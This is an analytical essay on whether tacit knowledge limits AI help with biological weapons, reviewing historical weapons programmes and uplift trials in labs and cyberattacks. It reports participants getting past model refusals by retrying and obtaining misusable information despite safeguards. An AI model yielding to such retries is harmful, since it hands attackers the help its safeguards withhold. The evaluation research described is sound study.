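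They then argue that what we call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, many of which people can describe. On their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. They asked three AI models from 2024 for help with a demanding virology task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

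The chemical case refutes the strongest version of the barrier argument, that nobody can do such work without training or a teacher. It doesn't show how often people manage it, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and someone who gave up after a month would probably have left no record. The man also gained practical skill by working at the problem for a long time, so his case suggests that people can teach themselves tacit knowledge, not that they can do without it.

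The argument from definition is weaker. A rule for balancing a bicycle is explicit knowledge, but someone who has read it still can't ride. Brent and McKelvey can show that a model describes each part of a task correctly, but not that a novice could then do the task, because no one tried to in their conversations with the models.

Some skills from chemistry surely transfer to biology, such as planning a long project, looking for the cause of a failure and carrying on after a bad week. But complexity is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge a task needs, because a procedure with many steps can still be predictable and a short one may depend heavily on the judgement of whoever does it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biology depends unusually heavily on tacit knowledge because living organisms are unpredictable and react to small differences in their surroundings and handling.

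People also teach themselves faster when they can see whether an attempt has worked. Collins's laser builders could tell at once whether their laser worked, but the physicists he studied who were building gravitational-wave detectors couldn't agree on whether anyone had a working one. If a novice gets less clear results from a biological project than from a chemical one, the chemical case will make self-teaching in biology look easier than it is. Brent and McKelvey's comparison of complexity doesn't settle whether the results are less clear.

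### Inexperience as a safeguard

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more careful version of the case. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological catastrophes, and have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that tacit knowledge is real and that some of it takes years to acquire, but they argue that people overestimate the barrier because they lump easy and difficult skills together.

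They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to recognise common problems takes weeks or months, adapting a method to local conditions takes months or years, and diagnosing a completely new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so the difficulty of becoming an expert gives little reassurance.

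Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Teenagers have done simple genetic experiments at home. These examples leave little doubt that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about people working alone, because students usually have equipment as well as teachers and classmates they can ask.

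The figures matter mainly because a safeguard that depends on inexperience does not stop people with experience, and universities train many more of them every year. Even if a lack of tacit knowledge stopped every novice, graduates would still be a concern.

The claim that misuse needs only basic skills is important, but outsiders can't easily check it because a detailed argument for it would be dangerous to publish. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would disagree with the claim, because she thinks that adapting methods is unavoidable and that making an organism is only the first stage of making a weapon. Jia and colleagues estimate that adapting a method takes months or years. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that every attacker has to do this, their estimate supports her view more than their own.

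Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, also sides with her, arguing that laboratory skill comes from mentors and practice, not reading. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, fall between the two camps. They found that information and communications technology had only partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

### Forty years of "de-skilling"

In her Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would "de-skill" biological weapons, meaning that untrained people could make them. They have said this about synthetic biology, then machines that make DNA, then the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now AI. In her view, they have made the same mistake each time by looking at what a technology does for one stage of making a weapon and ignoring the skills that the other stages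 need.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects language models and open biological software to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience".

Repeated false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of the next warning. But the absence of attacks doesn't show that the earlier technologies failed to reduce the skill needed, because the people who could have used them may not have wanted to attack anyone. Language models also differ from the earlier technologies in that they will answer questions about any stage of the work, whereas a DNA synthesiser helps with only one. Their answers may be better at some stages than at others.

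De-skilling happens in ordinary science. Collins listed several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine, one of which is that somebody builds a machine to do the hard part. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a recent example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University called AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments on DNA. Its users need much less practical skill than they would at a bench.

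However, people built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and the experiments did not involve living cells or animals. The work still required tacit knowledge, but the user didn't need it because the staff had it. For an attacker, the obstacle would then be getting someone to let them use the laboratory.

### An observation that would separate the two sides

Both sides agree that basic techniques are fairly quick to learn and that expert judgement is not. They disagree about how much judgement an attack needs, which nobody can safely test in public. They also disagree about whether written guidance and practice can replace an experienced colleague, but researchers could test that with a harmless task.

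The test would need people without laboratory training to carry out a project with several linked stages, in a laboratory other than the one where the method was developed. One group would have books and the internet, another would also have an AI model, and a third would have an experienced scientist working beside them. If the group with the model did nearly as well as the supervised group, the result would support Brent and McKelvey. If only the supervised group did well, even though the model's advice was correct, the result would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

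Researchers would have to check the models' advice, because a novice who fails after following bad instructions provides little evidence about tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models had often given wrong advice in one earlier trial. The test would also have to last for months to provide any evidence about teams. The task would have to depend on unpublished details, which rules out Collins's laser because he has now explained the short wire in print.

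## Bioweapons programmes: people, organisation and time

A Soviet institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed written instructions for making it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory's staff couldn't make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even with the team's help, adapting the work to the new site took another three years. The whole transfer took five years, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

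The visitors may have helped partly by answering questions, which a language model can also do but a set of instructions can't. Poor instructions are a less plausible explanation for the three years of adaptation, because by then the factory had help from the people who knew the weapon best. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle for bioweapons programmes was building up knowledge inside an organisation and keeping it there.

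### Three programmes compared

Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* compares the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, drawing on interviews with more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of United Nations inspectors. The Soviet programme began with a secret decree in 1928, expanded greatly after 1971 and officially ended in 1992. Iraq's early efforts were faltering by the late 1970s. The government restarted them in 1983, and UN inspectors effectively ended them in the 1990s. The third programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, which tried to make biological weapons in the years before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

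Most of the figures for money and years below come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

| | Soviet Union | Iraq | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 65,000 | About 100 or about 500 | Around six leading members, with helpers |
| Money | About $35 billion | Over $80 million in the last five years | About $10 million |
| Years | About 60 | About 20, with a lull | About 6 |
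| Continuity | Purges in the early years, steadier from the 1970s | Restarted in 1983, research group moved in 1987 | Much the same leaders, but repeated interruptions |
| Result | A large arsenal | Weapons deployed in 1991 but never used | No known deaths from its biological weapons |

These figures are rough. Smithson puts Iraq's staff at about 500 and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book puts it at about 100, even though inspectors spent years taking the programme apart. The Soviet total is only a guide to scale, because it converts a secret programme's spending in a planned economy into dollars. Smithson also reports that some of the newest Soviet designs became usable weapons, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they never got past the exploratory stage.

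In the table, the programme with the most people, money and time got furthest, and the one with the least got nowhere. We would expect that if only resources mattered, so the table doesn't show that organisation mattered. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on a further claim, that each programme achieved much less than its resources should have allowed. To judge that claim, we have to look at what happened inside the programmes.

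### How organisations fail to learn

In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s with a staff of leading civilian specialists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from weapons scientists from another site. American scientists, whose programme had started with no experienced people, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The comparison suggests that good teachers save a great deal of time, but it is loose because the programmes differed in many other ways and the scientists were recalling when they felt ready.

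Knowledge can build up over so many years only if people stay, talk to each other and admit when something has failed. Secret programmes tend to discourage all three.

Soviet managers recruited from the top universities, then told the newcomers not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. According to Smithson, the newcomers found this odd, because scientists learn so much from discussing their work with each other. The programme had four levels of clearance, and few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. In Iraq, soldiers who moved and guarded the weapons in 1991 may not have known that the weapons were biological.

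Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in the article *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. The Soviet rules did keep the programme secret, since no senior scientist defected until 1989. A state can put its scientists in closed cities and forbid them to travel, but the ransomware gang Conti had no such powers, and a single underpaid subordinate exposed its instructions.

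Staff losses and relocations also did damage. Stalin's police killed many of the early Soviet researchers and sent others to labour camps. Aum moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security reasons, and Philip Egert, reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), says that it lost know-how as a result. The roundtable's reviews also mention that, after a wave of retirements, the American nuclear weapons industry had trouble in the early 2000s reproducing a material it had made before.

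Politics also interfered with the science. Soviet leaders backed Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics, and his influence held back Soviet biology for decades, including in the weapons programme. Later, scientists under pressure to meet official targets sometimes faked results. Iraq at first recruited its best graduates, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling party mattered more than grades or technical skill. Iraqi scientists also won funding by pitching pet projects to officials who may not have understood them.

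The American programme shows that secrecy isn't the only thing that stops an organisation from learning. It ended before the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, so it never had to conceal a violation, and it could recruit from universities such as Harvard and MIT. Yet according to the book, it spent about $700 million over 27 years and produced only a small arsenal. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, blames divided management, repeated reorganisation and low priority.

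Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as the book says. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the country already had a long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may also have helped, by letting scientists avoid Moscow's attention. Iraq's few scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's attention. If Hymans is right, fragmentation could both slow the movement of knowledge between sites and protect the people producing it.

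Hymans also complains that the book never defines success. In 1979 an accidental leak from a Soviet military site killed dozens of people, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the weapon involved to the late 1980s. A programme can therefore be deadly years before it meets the military's requirements.

### What Aum's money didn't buy

Aum had educated members and money to spend. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gives biographies of six leaders closely involved in the cult's weapons work, including a physicist, a doctor, a chemist with a master's degree and a former medical research student from Kyoto University. The cult also spent about $7 million on a hopeless campaign in Japan's 1990 general election, about 70% of what it is thought to have spent on biological weapons in six years.

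Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, and his colleagues interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row. The study's second edition (2012) describes a dilemma that other groups are likely to share. A small circle of leaders did most of the important work themselves, and some even drove the trucks. This made the work easy to keep secret but cut the leaders off from people with skills they lacked.

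Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund projects, but it also left decisions to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara.

They had reason to be afraid of him too. In 1989, on Asahara's orders, senior members strangled a follower who wanted to leave. Later that year the doctor became distressed after taking part in another killing, and Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Followers who knew of this would have been slow to tell him that a project was failing, which would have limited how much he gained from their education.

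The study's ten main findings do not include a shortage of written information as a cause of failure. This is only modest evidence that Aum had all the text it needed, because the researchers deliberately left out some technical details. The head of the biological programme also refused to talk to them, and Japanese rules would have prevented an interview anyway. The researchers could not record their prison interviews, which lasted an hour at most. They therefore know more about how the cult worked than about exactly why its biological programme failed.

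### Why Danzig and his colleagues weren't reassured

Aum did not give up after its biological weapons failed. Danzig and colleagues were struck by the cult's persistence despite bizarre beliefs, wasted money and countless mistakes, and they found that repeated accidents did not deter it. Bleek also concludes, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, that failure did not deter the cult. The cult also turned to chemical weapons, and its two best-known nerve gas attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

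Another study, *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, attributes the cult's difficulties with engineering projects to fantastical thinking and capricious leadership. The chemical programme had the same problems and still killed people. Bad management evidently slows and weakens such a group, but it can't be relied on to stop the group.

Danzig and his colleagues therefore treat the earlier failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses Aum mainly as evidence of how hard biological weapons are to make. Both readings can be right, since a very hard task can still be possible for a group with enough time. We don't know whether Aum's biological programme would ever have worked, because the police broke up the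 cult after the subway attack.

Occasional police investigations, or the expectation of one, had also led Aum to suspend its weapons work several times earlier, even though Danzig and his colleagues call the police pursuit of the cult remarkably lax. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports similar effects in Iraq and the Soviet Union, where the threat of an inspection could make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. Each interruption sets a programme back by more than the days lost if people also lose records or have to settle in somewhere new.

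### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the hardest case for any argument that a biological attack requires an organisation. Somebody posted them to American news organisations and two senators that autumn. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone.

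Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies committee reviewed the FBI's scientific work and found in 2011 that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The committee wasn't asked to decide whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence. The FBI's conclusion that he was guilty may be correct, but it is less certain than a conviction would have made it.

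If the FBI is right, one man completed the whole attack chain without recruiting or managing anybody, which would refute the claim that every biological attack needs a large organisation. But he did benefit from an organisation, the Army, which had employed him for about two decades and given him access to the laboratory. He therefore needed no separate group to fund or train him, and no false identity to get in.

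An insider is the extreme case of one person being good at several stages. For an outsider, recruiting people, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work are separate obstacles, and the chance of overcoming all of them may be tiny. A trusted expert may already have overcome most of them before intending any harm. The risk then depends mostly on whether the expert decides to attack and whether colleagues notice.

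Better instructions would presumably have added little to what such a person already knew. The letters are therefore evidence that text isn't the bottleneck, at least for experts, and that organisation isn't always the bottleneck either. They are much weaker evidence about novices, who would lack both the expert's skill and the expert's access. The letters also killed far fewer people than the state programmes were preparing to kill, so the case doesn't show that one person could do what those programmes intended.

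If the FBI is wrong, we don't know how many people took part or what help they had, so we can learn almost nothing from the case about how much organisation an attack needs.

### Where text comes in

The programmes and the letters make it possible to say roughly what each stage requires.

| Stage | Text and planning | People and supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and funding | Proposals, arguments and budgets | Leaders who stay committed and keep paying |
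| Recruiting | Job descriptions and messages | Skilled people who will join and stay |
| Obtaining materials | Lists, orders and paperwork | Suppliers who will sell and officials who don't object |
| Laboratory work | Publications and reports | Experienced staff with somewhere to work |
| Production | Written procedures | A stable team and reliable supplies |
| Delivery | Plans and schedules | Equipment and people prepared to use it |
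| Secrecy | Rules and records | Everybody's silence |

Text can matter a great deal at the first stage, by helping to create the intention to pursue biological weapons. In the early 1980s, an Iraqi professor's written proposal to the president's office gave the country's faltering programme new energy. Egert quotes al-Qaeda's deputy leader as saying that his group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept repeating how easy such weapons were to make. Neither Iraq nor al-Qaeda went on to use one successfully.

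The later stages involve many documents, but having the documents doesn't complete the work. A purchase order, for example, still requires a willing supplier, and AI might write the order faster without making suppliers more willing to fill it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls can force a secret programme to buy from several sources, and that the items may not work well together. Staff then have more problems to solve, which may expose gaps in their knowledge.

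A language model could help more with the dilemma that Danzig and his colleagues describe. If a small group can ask a model about subjects its members don't understand, it has less need to bring in outsiders who might talk. How much less depends on whether the model's advice can replace a practised colleague, and the Soviet transfer gives some reason to doubt that it can. Unless the group ran its own model, the company running the model might also notice the group's questions.

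Models could also help with management by keeping records or drafting schedules, though they probably would not have solved the worst problems in these programmes. A model might tell the head of a project frankly that the work is going badly, but somebody would still have to report this to Asahara or Saddam Hussein.

### How much a few old programmes can tell us

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book draws on five programmes, those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. In the covert programmes, the same conditions tended to occur together. Iraq's had secrecy, a violent leader, political appointments and a late start, and Aum's had its own versions of all four. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each condition contributed, or whether a secret programme with a patient, sensible leader would do much better.

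Whether we judge a programme a success depends on what we think it was for. The book treats South Africa's as a failure, but Hymans points out that its main task was to supply poisons for assassinations, and it achieved that modest aim.

There is even less evidence about groups without state backing. According to Bleek, Aum's programme and the 2001 letters are the only two known attempts of their kind by non-state attackers. If we count the first as a failure and the second as a success, and assume that every such attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of exactly one success in two attempts is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so the record is equally consistent with a 10% and a 90% success rate.

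What happened inside the programmes is therefore better evidence than the number of successes. On their own, the five years at Stepnogorsk show that written instructions weren't enough there, but they can't show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere or with a less demanding aim.

The small number of known attempts doesn't show how hard bioweapons are to develop either, because most groups may have preferred other weapons. Egert suggests that terrorists can usually cause harm sooner and more reliably by simpler means.

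There may also be programmes nobody has found. American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme in 1969. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it failed to identify Iraq's main production site, which survived the bombing. But in 2002 it wrongly reported, with high confidence, that Iraq had an active programme. Smithson attributes some of the errors to groupthink. A well-run secret programme would be the hardest kind to detect, so the known cases may make bad management look more common than it is.

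Most of this evidence comes from before 1996, when no programme could buy the laboratory services or use the AI models available now. Fear presumably still makes people hide bad news, and programmes presumably still need to keep their teams together. But the time it takes a newcomer to become competent may have changed a great deal. In 2016, Eden asked which skills new gene-editing tools would still require. The same question applies to language models, and it can't be answered from interviews with people who learned their work in the 1970s.

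## Trials of people working with and without AI

Experiments can show how much a language model would help a newcomer today, which interviews about old programmes can't. Researchers give people a task that resembles part of an attack, let some of them use AI models, and see whether those people do better than the rest.

### How an uplift trial works

In these trials, researchers recruit people with similar experience and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. If people chose their own group, the most able or determined might mostly choose AI, which would make the model seem more helpful than it is. Both groups can usually use the internet, so the only planned difference between them is access to AI.

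The researchers should also decide before the trial what will count as success. Suppose AI makes no difference, and they take twenty independent measurements, each with a one in twenty chance of showing a difference by luck. The chance that at least one shows a difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Researchers who pick the most striking measurement afterwards will therefore often mistake luck for an effect of AI.

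Researchers often report results as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 2 means that people with AI succeeded twice as often. The 95 per cent interval around the ratio is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

That range is wide when few people succeed. If six of 100 people succeed with AI and three of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 2. If chance had led two fewer people to succeed with AI and two more to succeed without it, the ratio would have been 0.8, and AI would have looked harmful. If 60 and 30 people had succeeded instead, the same changes would have moved the ratio only from 2 to 1.8. A trial of a very hard task can therefore include many people and still measure AI's effect imprecisely, because nearly everybody fails.

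### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices took part over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

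Participants had five tasks: a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid, three core tasks (keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a measurement task. Together, the core tasks roughly modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the groups' samples and shuffled them together, so the staff assessing them couldn't tell who had used AI.

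Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters as with AI multiplying it by two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than the trial produced. They chose its size assuming that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Because the internet group had so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

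The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about the ratio between the two groups. They predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. A gain of 15 percentage points now looks very unlikely for those models and those people, but AI could still have doubled a very low success rate.

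The separate tasks, for which Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, has published the success rates, give a fuller picture.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

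If success at each of the three core tasks had been independent, about 1 per cent of the internet group and 2 per cent of the AI group would have completed all of them. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to make the virus. The same capable people also seem to have tended to succeed at several tasks.

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, though its higher success rate was statistically significant only when the researchers left out people who had missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find this work hard because biologists judge by eye whether their cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group learned to do it in eight weeks without AI or a teacher.

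Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so that each result helps to estimate the others. The model suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.3. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, it uses much more of the data, and a modest benefit is probably the best guess.

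People with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step usually can't reach the later ones, so one early advantage can affect the results for several steps. They estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

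Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description, much as visiting a laboratory helped the British laser builders. Participants who used AI more were not detectably more successful with the cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

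The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the results into one project. Participants didn't have to buy anything suspicious, hide their work or keep a team together. The trial also had no third group working with an experienced scientist, so it can't show how much of a scientist's help a model can replace.

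### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day project with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one without.

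That is weak evidence even for a large effect. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished either way, randomly dividing the ten would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four successes with AI and three without, but it also reports that only one more person in the internet group succeeded on that attempt, which would make two without AI.

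The observations may be more useful than the totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. ChatGPT o1 didn't seem to have this problem, but people complained that its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like theirs should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. This seems partly right, because Active Site's trial had 153 participants and still couldn't settle its main question. But close observation of ten people can't show whether a common mistake would have stopped them, so researchers need large trials as well.

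Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, according to a comparison of published trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. With so few people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

### The same question at a desk

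The results are very different when people only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on paper or with a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer problems, some with AI and the others without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

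Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four. That comparison slightly favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study has other weaknesses, such as participants finding some of the questions online, but these could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

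About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A novice might ask a vague question, ignore a correct answer or choose the worst of several suggestions.

### Why the two results can both be true

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people answered written questions correctly, and a model can sometimes supply the whole answer. Active Site measured whether people had produced living cells and working samples by the end, which also requires laboratory work that a model doesn't do by answering questions. If a correct answer is only one of several things a person needs, a fourfold improvement in answers may lead to a much smaller improvement in laboratory results.

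The ratio also depends on how well people do without AI. Fifty-five per cent of the internet group kept their cells alive, so even perfect assistance could not have produced a ratio above 1.8. The ratio can be much larger when the control group gets very little right. But this explains only part of the gap, because hardly anybody completed the harder laboratory tasks, which left plenty of room for AI to help.

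A written test also leaves out some of the novice's work, because it includes a clear question and the information needed to answer it. In a laboratory, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from four cities. She argues that, similarly, a model that can find errors planted in a published method may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed.

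Newer tests are designed to include some of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may be clearer than what scientists see every day. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

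This resembles the novices' trouble, since the knowledge was available but nobody had asked for the right piece of it. The scores may be a little harsh, because the criteria came from what each laboratory decided and scientists sometimes have more than one sensible next step. But even with a generous allowance for this, the scores would still be far below the near-perfect ones that models now get on many other tests.

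### What the transcripts showed

A simpler possible explanation for Active Site's result was that the models had given bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed frequent errors on the DNA task. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reported how much those errors mattered. They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the choice of materials and method for assembling the DNA, a step that people could complete entirely at a desk.

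In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 went on to complete the task. On those figures, 44 people had what they needed and failed at the bench, which would be strong evidence that practical skill was the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person used in the last attempt and found that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. So 27 of the 44 apparent failures at the bench had been certain to fail before the practical work began. Counting only those 29 people raises the success rate from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29).

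This weakens the argument that the trial showed tacit knowledge to be a barrier. Choosing materials from written information is the kind of work people expect to use a language model for. If the model gets it wrong, we can't tell from a later failure whether the person could have done the practical part with correct advice.

Practical skill still mattered. Of the 29 people who made workable choices, 17 failed. If the other 27 were less able, they might have failed even more often with workable choices, so the true success rate at the bench could be lower than 41 per cent. The internet group also did about as well on this task as the AI group, without any AI advice that could have misled them. Bad advice therefore better explains why AI didn't help than why novices found the work difficult.

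Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could also point out that, as she predicted, novices didn't know enough to reject the wrong advice. But this ignorance offers less protection as models make fewer errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and were much better at handling the badly written questions that novices tend to ask.

One member of the team, Nelly Mak, also worked on the essay in which Jia and colleagues called inexperience a weak safeguard, so the reanalysis came partly from people who already doubted the tacit knowledge barrier. However, its main finding rests on participants' notebook entries, which leaves less room for opinion than most claims in this dispute. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find more uplift. That is likely, but better advice in a conversation doesn't guarantee better results in the lab, and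 it would take another trial to find out how much of the improvement carries over.

### Hacking with and without a chatbot

If practical laboratory skill were the only thing limiting AI's help, we would expect AI to help novices much more with hacking, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. RAND tested this for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical experience, three practice attack chains, each with several linked stages. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

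The trial found no clear gain in the number of people who completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so they provide little evidence about its effect, as with Active Site's core sequence. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. AI may narrow the gap between novices and trained people, but the evidence for this was also weak.

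AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue. AI also seems to have made it easier for Active Site's novices to get started. In both trials, people still had to get through the later stages, and those who needed AI to get past the first may have been less prepared for the rest.

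Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These speedups would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample, because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish, their long times would make AI look less useful than it was.

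Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 per cent of those had to try three or more times to get past a refusal. The result therefore partly reflects the companies' safeguards, and a criminal using a model without them might have got more help.

The trial also became outdated quickly. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents could by then solve all of the trial's challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The original result is still good evidence that people using chatbots in 2025 struggled with a purely digital attack. The lack of a clear gain in Active Site's laboratory may therefore not have been due to the hands-on work, since people can also fail to make full use of a model when all the work is on a computer.

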